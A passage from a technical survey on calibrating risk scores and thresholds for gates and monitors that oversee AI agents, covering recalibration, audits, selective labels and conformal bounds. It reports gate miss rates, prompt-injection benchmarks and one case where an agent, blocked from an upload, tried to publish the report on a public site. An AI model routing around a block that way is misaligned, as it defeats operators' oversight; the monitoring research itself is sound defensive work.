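Suppose the recalibration map T is strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always gets a higher probability. Then, for any raw score s and threshold t, T(s) ≥ T(t) exactly when s ≥ t. A gate with the threshold T(t) on the recalibrated scores therefore stops the same actions as a gate with the threshold t on the raw scores.

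The argument also works in reverse. Any threshold on the recalibrated scores stops the highest-scoring actions down to some point, and a raw threshold at that point stops the same actions. An operator who can move the threshold freely therefore has the same gates to choose from before and after recalibration. This proof covers Platt scaling with a positive slope, temperature scaling and, in ordinary use, beta calibration.

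In the office example, 1% of harmless actions have a raw score of 0.60 or more. The Platt map from the previous section, with a = 0.5 and b = −2.5, turns 0.60 into about 0.09. If the office recalibrates and again sets its threshold at the score that 1% of harmless actions reach, the new threshold is about 0.09 and the office stops the same 180 actions.

The AUROC also stays the same because the order is unchanged, provided that the map never creates ties. *proxymate* (2026) includes this condition in its proof. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the result for any map that never decreases, which is too broad, since a map with a flat stretch gives different scores the same value and so creates ties. For uncertainty scores on a language model's function calls, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) concludes that recalibration affects where to put the threshold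 but not which score to prefer.

The proof does not cover calibration methods that act before the risk score is computed, such as temperature scaling of the label probabilities. For example, a guard might label each action "safe", "fraud" or "data leak" and use the combined probability of the two harmful labels as its risk score. One action has odds of 2.8 to 1 for fraud against safe and almost none for a leak, so its score is 2.8/3.8, or 0.74. Another has odds of 1.5 to 1 for each kind of harm, so its score is 3/4, or 0.75. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of each label against "safe". The scores become 7.84/8.84 = 0.89 and 4.5/5.5 = 0.82, so the first action now ranks higher. Temperature scaling cannot change the order when there are only two labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that temperature scaling with more than two labels can bring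 small improvements in ranking.

### Fixed thresholds, shared thresholds and severity

Recalibration does change decisions when something other than the scores sets the threshold. The office's cost-based threshold of 0.05 stays the same when the scores change, so under the same Platt map the gate allows actions with raw scores from 0.05 to about 0.29 that it would otherwise stop. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that isotonic calibration never raises the total cost of errors on the calibration set, whatever the relative cost of the two kinds of error, but the proof does not extend to new cases. A written policy can also set the threshold. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, report that recalibrating scores for restricted content in generated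 images changed the actions taken near the policy boundary.

Recalibration also changes decisions when several models or tools share a threshold. If the office scores emails with one model and payments with another, a raw score of 0.60 may mean a 5% chance of harm from the first and 50% from the second. A separate map for each model puts both on one scale, so a threshold of 0.05 means a 5% chance of harm for both. The same problem can arise within one agent. In their survey of agent uncertainty, Lin and colleagues discuss evidence that an agent's confidence that it needs a tool and its confidence in its final answer can be wrong in different directions, with one too high and the other too low. No single map corrects both, and the two errors have different consequences.

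Recalibration can also change which of two actions has the higher expected loss, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose one action has a raw score of 0.9 and could cost €1,000, and another has a raw score of 0.5 and could cost €2,000. Using the raw scores, the expected losses are €900 and €1,000, so the second action looks worse. The Platt map turns 0.9 into 0.20 and 0.5 into 0.08, which changes the expected losses to about €200 and €150, so the first looks worse. A strictly increasing map keeps the probabilities in the same order but usually changes their ratio, which determines, for given severities, which expected loss is larger.

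### Separate maps for separate tools

Using a separate calibration map for each tool can change the order of actions from different tools, even if every map is strictly increasing. In this invented example, each of the office assistant's emails and payments gets one of two raw scores. Its calibrated score is the observed share of harmful actions among those with the same tool and raw score.

| Tool | Raw score | Actions | Harmful | Calibrated score |
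|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.70 | 200 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Payment | 0.60 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Email | 0.30 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Payment | 0.20 | 250 | 5 | 0.02 |

Recalibration keeps the order of actions within each tool, but it moves payments scored 0.60 above emails scored 0.70, and payments scored 0.20 above emails scored 0.30. The office can then choose thresholds that stop fewer actions and catch more of the 38 harmful ones. The strictest useful threshold on the raw scores stops 200 actions and catches 12 harmful ones, while the strictest on the calibrated scores stops 50 and catches 20. Among lenient thresholds, a raw threshold of 0.30 stops 1,250 actions and catches 33 harmful ones, while a calibrated threshold of 0.02 stops 500 and catches 37.

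The AUROC across both tools combined rises from 0.77 to 0.92, but it remains 0.88 for emails and 0.85 for payments. The improvement comes from information the raw score did not use, that about 8% of payments but only 1% of emails are harmful. The office could get the same gates without probabilities by setting a raw threshold for each tool. For example, the calibrated threshold of 0.02 is equivalent to a raw threshold of 0.20 for payments and 0.70 for emails. Calibration helps the office choose those two thresholds consistently.

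A score can even rank cases perfectly within every group but poorly across groups. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi construct such a score in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026). It depends mostly on which group a case belongs to. With three equally common groups, a random harmful case and a random harmless case come from the same group a third of the time, and the score then orders them correctly. When they come from different groups, the score orders them correctly half the time, so the overall AUROC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.67. Subtracting a different constant from the scores in each group would raise the overall AUROC to 1.

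Movahhedrad and colleagues also looked for such effects in real scores, comparing 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 saved answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to four benchmarks, three of question answering and one of school mathematics. In the half of the data held out for confirmation, there were 239 pairs in which the same score did better on every benchmark. In 66 of these pairs, the other score did better on some mixture of the four. Replacing each score with its rank within its benchmark removed all 66 reversals. The results depended heavily on how the answers were graded, however. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 held in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer.

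Ranking scores within each group does not calibrate them. In the office, the emails scored 0.70 are the top sixth of all emails, and the payments scored 0.60 are the top sixth of all payments. Rank alignment would give both the same score, although 6% of those emails and 40% of those payments are harmful.

Cases can also be grouped by similarity instead of by tool name. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) automatically clustered code changes by the similarity of their text and raw scores, then fitted a Platt map to each cluster, a method they call local Platt scaling. Changes that belonged to no cluster got either a map fitted to all the data or no map. The scores estimate the chance that a change written by a language model is correct, so a higher score is better. They compared one global map with local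 maps for 14 open models, using as the score the lowest probability the model gave to any token, or piece of text, in its answer.

On changes requested by human code reviewers, local maps lowered the ECE for 12 of the 14 models when any net progress towards the reference solution counted as correct. For Qwen2.5-72B, it fell from 0.20 to 0.08. On program repair, where the global map already had an ECE of 0.08 or less, local maps lowered it by at most 0.05. The reviewers' requests varied more than the repair tasks, and their test cases differed from the training cases. The comparison favours local maps somewhat, because the researchers picked the clustering settings that gave the best calibration on the test cases. They found that 20% to 40% of those cases would have been enough to pick nearly the same settings.

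The study also shows that recalibration can make a threshold look useless without changing the ranking. The researchers applied global Platt scaling to the average token probability for program repair, counting only an exact match with the reference solution as correct. For 5 of the 14 models, all the rescaled scores fell into a single one of ten equal-width bins. The researchers treat such scores as unfit for thresholds, but by the proof above, a nearly flat Platt curve still preserves the original order in the later decimal places. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 would then put every output on the same side, but a threshold chosen between two nearly equal values could work as well as one on the raw score, unless the software rounds the probabilities.

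### Ties from isotonic regression

Isotonic regression gives every action in a block the same probability, so a gate can no longer separate those actions. The eight actions in the previous section's example had eight distinct raw scores but only four probabilities, 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 1. A threshold of 0.6 on the raw score would stop the top three actions. After isotonic regression, a gate can stop only zero, one, four, six or all eight.

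Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, worked out the largest number of distinct probabilities the method can produce. Each probability is the share of harmful cases in a block, such as 1/2 or 2/3, and no two blocks can have the same share. Small blocks allow only a few different shares, so more distinct values require larger blocks. Eighteen cases give at most seven values, and n cases give at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3), or about 88 for 1,000 cases. When harm is rare, the limit is often lower, because every block with a probability above zero must contain a harmful case. A calibration set of 10,000 actions with 100 harmful ones can give at most 101 values.

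*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) shows that isotonic regression turns the ROC curve on the calibration set into its convex hull, keeping the operating points at the corners of the hull and dropping those beneath it. In the eight-action example, stopping the top three actions catches two of the four harmful ones with one false alarm, while stopping the top four catches three, also with one false alarm. Losing the top-three threshold therefore does no harm in this example. The AUROC on those eight actions rises from 0.75 to 0.84, but it is measured on the same labels used to fit the recalibration.

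The loss matters when the office has a fixed limit on false alarms. Suppose isotonic regression merges all raw scores from 0.55 to 0.65 into one block, with 40 harmless actions on each side of the old threshold of 0.60. The office can no longer stop 99 harmless actions. It must stop either the whole block, for a total of 139 (1.4%), or none of it, for a total of 59 (0.6%). The office can avoid this by keeping the raw score alongside the probability and using the raw score for the rate-based threshold.

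### "Calibration Is Not Control"

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests what recalibration does for a monitor that watches an agent and can let it continue, hand the task to a stronger system, or quit. The risk score estimates how likely the agent is to fail its task if it continues, not how likely an action is to be harmful. Two runs may both have an 82% chance of failing even though a handoff would rescue only one of them, and no threshold on the failure score can treat the two runs differently.

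To find out which action was best, the researchers used a method they call prefix branching. They saved an agent's run, replayed it to a chosen step, and checked that the replay matched the original at every step. They then carried out each of the three possible actions from that point and recorded how each run ended. Ordinary logs contain only the outcome of the action taken. The monitor learns from the branched outcomes beforehand and, in use, picks one action without branching.

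The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with two small agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A success scored 1 point, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with 0.05 points deducted for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. Regret is the average number of points by which the branch the monitor chose fell short of the best branch. In 26 runs, covering 568 test states and 84 held-out tasks, an expert planner built into the simulation took over after a handoff.

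The researchers recalibrated two scores, the agent's own stated confidence and the learned failure score, and chose new thresholds after each change.

| Score | Map | ECE | Brier score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | none | 0.463 | 0.397 | 0.318 |
| Stated confidence | Platt | 0.006 | 0.110 | 0.318 |
| Stated confidence | isotonic | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.318 |
| Failure score | none | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.358 |
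| Failure score | Platt | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.358 |
| Failure score | isotonic | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.462 |

Platt scaling nearly eliminated the confidence score's calibration error and left its regret unchanged. The proof shows that the set of possible gates stays the same, but it does not guarantee equal regret, because a threshold search on limited data could have chosen a different gate. Isotonic regression created ties in the failure score and worsened both its calibration and its regret. It did not change the confidence score's regret, so ties do not always increase it.

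Changing what the score predicts had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues kept the same 26 input features, type of model and two-threshold rule, and changed only the training labels. Regret was 0.513 for a score trained to predict failure and 0.094 for one trained to predict the points that a handoff would earn. (These runs pooled the data differently, so the values are not comparable with those in the table above.) The gain held up in a second set of eight runs. It came mostly from states in the middle of an episode, where regret fell from 0.295 to 0.098. The failure score did worse because it did not separate states where a handoff was best from states where quitting was best. In the branches, a handoff was best in 46% of states with a failure score above 0.7 and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed along the whole range.

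The online test used 300 new ALFWorld tasks and GPT-5.4 as the stronger system. The researchers froze the monitors before the test.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand off | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Thresholds on the failure score | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Monitor trained on branch outcomes | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |

The monitor trained on outcomes handed off less often and succeeded more often than the thresholds on the failure score. It also earned more points in all six runs. But quitting after the first step would have earned −0.01, so even the best monitor did barely better than that under this scoring rule. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from better quitting.

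The results may not hold for stronger agents or for work outside a simulation. Branching needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and an office can't do that once it has sent an email. The benefit also varied between benchmarks. Replacing the failure-score thresholds with a monitor trained on outcomes cut regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.076 on the simulated science tasks of ScienceWorld, 0.029 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.019 on the questions of HotpotQA, where the confidence interval included zero. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the only intervention was to have the same small model check its own answer. Replacing that check with one that always gave the right answer raised the gain on GSM8K from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak check had limited the gain there, but it barely changed the gain on HotpotQA.

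The same replacement shows when a risk score is enough. If an intervention always succeeds, its value depends only on the chance that the agent would otherwise fail. With the costs used in that test, intervening was best whenever this chance exceeded 1/15. A gate that blocks an action is close to this case, because blocking prevents the harm whatever the action is. If the gate instead sends actions to a clerk, two actions with the same probability of harm can differ in how much a review is worth, because the clerk may spot altered bank details but miss a payroll file disguised as a routine attachment.

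### Comparing risks and auditing

Defenders of calibration can reply that risk scores are rarely used only for a gate. The office may also want to add up the expected losses of a day's actions, apply one policy to several tools, or use limited review time where it prevents the most harm. Ranks within a single tool are not enough for any of these. Auditors also need probabilities, because they can't compare the sum of raw scores with the number of harmful actions they find. If the calibrated probabilities for the actions that ran last quarter add up to 12, a full review should find about 12 harmful ones. Finding 40 would show that the recalibration map no longer fits.

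The case for calibration is strongest where the user acts on the number itself. Rossellini and colleagues prove that isotonic regression's calibration error shrinks as the calibration set grows, whatever the distribution of the data, and that this limits how much a decision-maker could gain by consistently replacing one choice with another. Platt scaling can have no such guarantee, because its outputs are practically all distinct. The proof for isotonic regression relies on its producing only a few distinct values, which also removes some of the available thresholds. The guaranteed improvement is slow, since halving the bound takes roughly 64 times as many cases.

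Calibration does not remove errors that come from giving unlike cases the same score. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call the loss from these errors grouping loss. If half the actions scored 0.30 are harmful 5% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, the score is perfectly calibrated, but a gate with a threshold of 0.40 lets both halves run. The paper derives estimates of how much of the loss from bad decisions recalibration can remove and how much requires a better model. Fitting a separate recalibration map for each tool removes some of the grouping loss if actions with the same score have different harm rates across tools.

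Zhang and colleagues' own experiments support the reply in one respect. Among monitors that differed only in their training target, the one with the lowest regret (0.069) predicted the points from continuing and the points from a handoff, then compared the two. This works only if both predictions are on the same scale. Applying a strictly increasing map to just one of them would preserve its ranking but could change which action the monitor picks.

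## Which labelled outcomes does a threshold need, and how many?

Setting a threshold to hold a miss rate requires actions labelled harmful, and holding a false-positive rate requires actions labelled harmless. The office had both because staff judged all 10,000 actions, including those the gate stopped. Most operators have to assemble labels from benchmarks, people's approvals and refusals, incident logs and sandbox tests, each of which measures something slightly different from harm.

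### Where labels come from

Benchmark annotators follow a written policy, so their labels are fairly consistent, but the cases they label may not resemble an agent's actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, had 23 language models score the risk of items from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent that has email, banking and travel tools. The 97 user tasks and 35 attackers' goals were all written as instructions, with no tool calls or history.

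The same call can be harmless if the user asked for it and harmful if a planted instruction did, so labels attached only to the call's text, without the history that led to it, can't distinguish the two cases. Ray built 123 pairs that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs, but a model with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108.

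Approvals and refusals come from real work and take no extra effort to collect, but Claude Code's users approve nearly all prompts, many apparently by reflex. Anthropic's test with hidden dangerous commands, described in the first section, lets us work out how such labels would affect an evaluation.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gate blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Gate allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

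Every command was dangerous, and the gate missed 11% of them. An evaluator who treated refused commands as harmful and approved ones as harmless would instead find that the gate missed 6 of 143 harmful commands, or 4%, and stopped 800 of 910 harmless ones, or 88%. The labels also get worse as people tire. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A user may also refuse a command only because they wanted something else.

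Incident logs record real harm or near misses, but only those that somebody noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may also be hard for a classifier to catch. Anthropic took its 52 real incidents from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test of the same gate, used 253 actions from tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic had reported, largely because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. The classifier's miss rate therefore understates that of the whole gate.

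A language model can also grade logs after the fact. Anthropic used one to rate the severity of harm in production sessions and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those run under the automatic gate. The company's safety pipeline had flagged all these sessions, so the percentages don't show how common such harm is in ordinary sessions, and they exclude any harm the pipeline missed.

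In a sandbox, researchers can let a harmful action run and see what happens, and with prefix replay they can try every decision from the same point. But a sandbox contains only the harms that its builders thought of. Claude Code's gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on real incidents. Outcomes may also depend more on the agent than on the gate. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the latest Claude models with the gate on. Only 0.09% succeeded on average with the gate off, so the evaluators could learn little about the gate from this test.

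### Selective labels

Stopping an action also prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so testing a prediction on them alone can mislead. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) cites similar cases in medical testing, credit, hiring and content moderation.

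Suppose the office stops reviewing blocked actions and keeps its threshold at 0.60. Its log then contains 9,820 actions that ran, 19 of them harmful, and no outcomes for the 180 it stopped. The true miss rate is 19%, but the rate calculated from the log alone is 100%, because every harmful action in the log got through. Counting all 180 stopped actions as harmful gives 19 in 199, or about 10%.

The office can still use the log to evaluate a stricter threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would have stopped 12 more harmful actions and 388 more harmless ones, which the office knows because all 400 ran. It can't evaluate a looser threshold, or fit a calibration map above 0.60, because no action that scored above 0.60 has an outcome.

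Some missing labels can be recovered. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that exist only if the decision-maker accepts the case. If the gate stops a payment, a clerk can still phone the supplier to check whether the invoice's bank details were altered. But no one can find out whether a mass email would have driven customers away unless it is sent. If an operator defines harm as breaking a written rule, instead of by its consequences, a reviewer can label many cases of the second kind, though the quality of those labels depends on the rule and the reviewer.

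Analysts often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail when decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. A fixed threshold is an extreme case, since no action scoring above 0.60 ever runs and there are no outcomes in that range to reweight. They propose using experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent. That might suit a clerk who checks every payment to a new account, but it would produce very poor labels from users who approve every action they are shown.

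*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) summarises a method by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses differences between decision-makers. If a lenient and a strict clerk receive comparable payments, the lenient clerk's record shows how some of the payments refused by the strict clerk would have turned out. A single automatic gate allows no such comparison unless the operator varies its threshold at random. The 2026 paper, on predicting recovery in neurological patients, uses standard measures where the outcome is known and experts' estimates where treatment decisions have hidden it. An office could likewise report the results of actions that ran, and separately report clerks' opinions on actions that did not.

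A model can also fill in the missing labels, but it learns from actions that ran and must extrapolate to actions that were stopped. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies the underlying difficulty as evaluating a system on data collected under the system one hopes to improve.

### Randomised audits

Random audits avoid the extrapolation. The office picks some actions at random, including stopped ones, and has a careful reviewer judge them or runs them in a sandbox, so no real harm has to occur. The chance of an audit may differ between groups of actions as long as it is known and never zero. The office then weights each audited action by 1 divided by its chance of selection, which is called inverse-probability weighting.

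Suppose the office audits half of the 180 stopped actions and a tenth of the 9,820 that ran. On average it finds 40.5 harmful actions among the stopped ones and 1.9 among the others. The raw counts give a miss rate of 1.9/42.4, or 4.5%. Weighting the counts by 2 and 10, the inverses of the audit rates, gives 81 and 19, and so the correct miss rate of 19%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which studies how to choose between service designs using automated scores and human audits, proves that without this correction an estimate can stay wrong however many audits there are.

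The weighted estimate is right on average but noisy, because it is based on about two harmful actions. Its standard error is 13 misses, against a true value of 19, and in 14% of such audits the reviewers would find no misses. Auditing half of the 400 actions scored from 0.30 to 0.59, where more of the misses are, adds 160 reviews and reduces the standard error to about 9.

Audits can also enforce a limit on the error rate instead of measuring it, but random auditing has to check most decisions to enforce a low limit. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses as its baseline a rule that audits each decision with probability 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate. On average, only a share α of decisions goes unchecked, so even if all of those were wrong, the expected error rate would be α. A 5% limit therefore means auditing 95% of decisions. The paper's own methods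 use the model's confidence to choose what to audit, and it tests them on safety verification and data labelling.

### How blocking changes the agent's next proposal

Logs from an agent without a gate cover every outcome, but the agent may behave differently once a gate is in place. When Claude Code's gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way, but the alternative can be worse. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the gate blocked. A block could prompt the same kind of detour as that failed upload, and a log of successful uploads would not show it.

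Ray proves that logs recorded without a gate can't be used to determine how many harmless actions a gate must block to prevent all harm. For example, two agents might each propose two actions, all with the same score. The first action is harmful with probability q. If it runs, the second is always harmless for both agents, so their logs without a gate look identical. If the gate blocks the first action, agent A proposes something harmless, while agent B proposes something harmful with probability p. A gate that must never let harm through has to block the first action for both agents and the second for agent B, but it can let agent A's second action run. With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the gate stops an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run for agent A and 1.4 for agent B.

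Ray also reran a small agent on 389 AgentDojo tasks with and without a gate. For one gate, 29 attacks succeeded only in the run without it and 22 only in the run with it. Some of those changes may be chance variation between runs, but a log-based estimate would have predicted the prevented attacks and none of the new ones. A second gate did much better, with 34 attacks prevented and 5 new ones, but in a larger set of runs it blocked 78% of the agent's calls.

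A gate can also change its own later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that schedules jet-engine maintenance. The monitor compares each new prediction of an engine's remaining life with predictions it has already accepted. After a rejection, the accepted history stays as it was, so the next reading faces an outdated comparison and may be rejected too. The researchers first set the threshold on individual readings, as if the monitor had accepted every one, aiming for 5% false alarms. When run on simulated engine data, the monitor raised alarms on 14% of clean readings. They then ran the whole monitor over each engine's full history at every candidate threshold and chose a threshold from the results, which reduced the rate to 3%.

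This repair works because the monitor's decisions do not affect an engine's readings. An agent's proposals change with those decisions, so an operator has to rerun the agent with the gate in place at each threshold worth considering.

### How many harmful cases show a low miss rate

Suppose a gate with a fixed threshold catches all n harmful test cases. If its true miss rate were r and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A perfect result on 59 cases therefore supports a miss rate under 5% at 95% confidence, while 58 cases are just too few. When there are no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/n.

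At a base rate of 1%, collecting 59 harmful cases takes about 5,900 logged actions on average, or about 7,200 if the office wants to be 95% sure of getting them. Someone must also determine which actions were harmful, including among those the gate stopped.

If the gate misses x of n harmful cases, the corresponding limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the miss rate at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%. The table shows how many harmful cases are needed to bring this bound to the target or below.

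| Target miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Logged actions for no misses, at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 2,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 29,900 |

The gate missed nine of Claude Code's 52 real incidents, which gives an upper bound of 28% on its miss rate. Even if it had caught all 52, the upper bound would have been 5.6%, so the set was too small to show a miss rate under 5%.

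If each tool has its own threshold, each needs its own labelled harmful cases. In the earlier example with emails and payments, about 8% of payments and 1% of emails were harmful, so collecting 59 harmful cases takes about 710 payments but about 5,400 emails. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets Clopper–Pearson thresholds for groups of multiple-choice questions and skips any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases. If all the groups' limits have to hold at once, each needs a higher confidence level. With five groups, each at 99% instead of 95%, the minimum per group for a 10% limit rises from 29 cases to 44.

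Near-duplicates inflate the count of labelled outcomes. Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts without a successful attack would give an upper bound of 0.4% on the attack success rate if they were independent. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent cases and the bound would be 4.1%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets separate thresholds for the different roles that fields play in a tool call, notes that fields from the same episode may be correlated, in which case counting each one overstates the evidence. Its main results still count every field. Using one field per episode is more cautious.

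Harmless cases are much easier to find. The office collects 59 of them in roughly its first 60 actions. This is one reason operators often fix the false-positive rate and accept whatever miss rate results. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) build detectors of unsafe text from safe examples alone. On the open model Llama 3 8B, their better detector had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.97 for a classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples. Estimating such a detector's miss rate still requires harmful cases.

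### Neyman–Pearson thresholds

The counts above apply to a threshold fixed before the test. A threshold, like a calibration map, looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. The Neyman–Pearson approach keeps one kind of error below a set limit with high probability, then makes the other as small as possible.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold whose false-positive rate in the data was at most 5%. The true false-positive rate was at most 5% for only about half of these thresholds, and cross-validation did no better.

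Their solution sorts the scores of n harmless cases that played no part in training the classifier and places the threshold at the k-th smallest. The chance that the true false-positive rate then exceeds the limit α is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j)·(1 − α)ʲ·αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than the accepted risk, such as 5%. For the office's limit of 1%, this leaves at most 82 of the 9,900 harmless actions above the threshold, instead of 99.

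The same method can cap the miss rate if the scale is reversed. The threshold is then set using harmful cases and sits near the bottom of their scores. The lowest harmful score is the most cautious position, so if its risk of exceeding the limit is too high, no position is good enough. Setting k = n in the formula gives (1 − α)ⁿ, so a 5% limit at 95% confidence again needs at least 59 cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this minimum applies only to the cases held out for the threshold. The guarantee sets no minimum for training cases.

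### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs fewer cases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a way to keep the expected value of an error measure, such as the miss rate, below a chosen limit. For a miss rate, the rule is to take the n harmful calibration scores in increasing order and put the threshold at number

j = floor((n + 1)·α),

where floor means rounding down. The gate stops every action that scores at or above this value.

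If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the n calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, ignoring ties. The gate misses the action only if its score is among the lowest j, which has probability j/(n + 1). The rule works because it keeps this probability at or below α.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the combined calibration and future cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. For a miss rate, only the harmful actions have to be exchangeable, so the guarantee still holds if the base rate changes, as long as the harmful actions come from the same distribution as before. The next section covers what happens when exchangeability fails.

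With n = 19 and α = 5%, j is 1, so 19 harmful cases are enough, whereas the Neyman–Pearson threshold needs 59. The guarantee holds only on average over both the calibration set and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. An operator has only one calibration set, and with 19 cases the true miss rate will exceed 5% for 38% of such sets.

The table compares the rules for 100 harmful calibration cases and a 5% limit.

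| Rule | Calibration cases missed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% missed in the data | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Neyman–Pearson at 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

In the office's data, seven of the 100 harmful actions scored below 0.30. All three thresholds would therefore be below 0.30, and the gate would stop all 580 actions that scored 0.30 or more, plus some that scored lower.

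*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the conformal rule to a model that either submits an answer to a reasoning problem or abstains. With 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5% wrong submissions, j is 19, so at most 18 wrong answers pass in calibration. The expected rate of wrong submissions is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%. According to the paper, the rate on a given test set can still exceed the limit.

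Later work does not always describe conformal risk control reliably. Salem and colleagues present it as a Clopper–Pearson bound that holds with a chosen probability, which is a stronger guarantee than the original one. Papers also differ in the quantity they control. The limit in *CORA*, described in the first section, is a share of all actions instead of a share of the harmful ones.

An operator can use Learn-Then-Test to set a high-probability limit on other kinds of error. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes the method alongside conformal risk control. Learn-Then-Test tests each candidate threshold with an upper confidence bound and corrects for the number of candidates. It needs no such correction if it tests them in an order fixed beforehand.

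A gate that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches over system prompts instead. It looks for a prompt that lets through as many harmless inputs as possible while its miss rate on attacks is certified, with a chosen confidence, to be below a limit. This method still requires labelled attacks.

### A calibrated gate for a ten-step agent

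Ray's gate extends conformal risk control from single actions to whole episodes. An agent takes up to H steps, and the operator wants at most a share δ of episodes to include a harmful action that ran. The gate divides this allowance equally, so each step gets a miss-rate limit of δ/H. It sorts the scores of n harmful calibration actions and puts the threshold at the

floor((n + 1)·δ/H)-th smallest.

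If that number is zero, the threshold drops to minus infinity and the gate blocks everything.

For δ = 0.05 and H = 10, the limit per step is δ/H = 0.005. With n harmful examples, the gate blocks every action until (n + 1) × 0.005 reaches 1, which happens at n = 199. The threshold then sits at the lowest harmful score, and it moves up to the second lowest at n = 399. At the office's base rate, 199 harmful examples take about 19,900 logged actions, or two quarters of work. A single-step gate with the same δ needs only 19 harmful examples.

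The chance that a harmful action runs at a given step is the chance that the agent proposes one, multiplied by the miss rate. The proof sets the first factor to 1, its largest possible value, so each step contributes at most δ/H. Adding up all H steps gives the guaranteed bound of δ.

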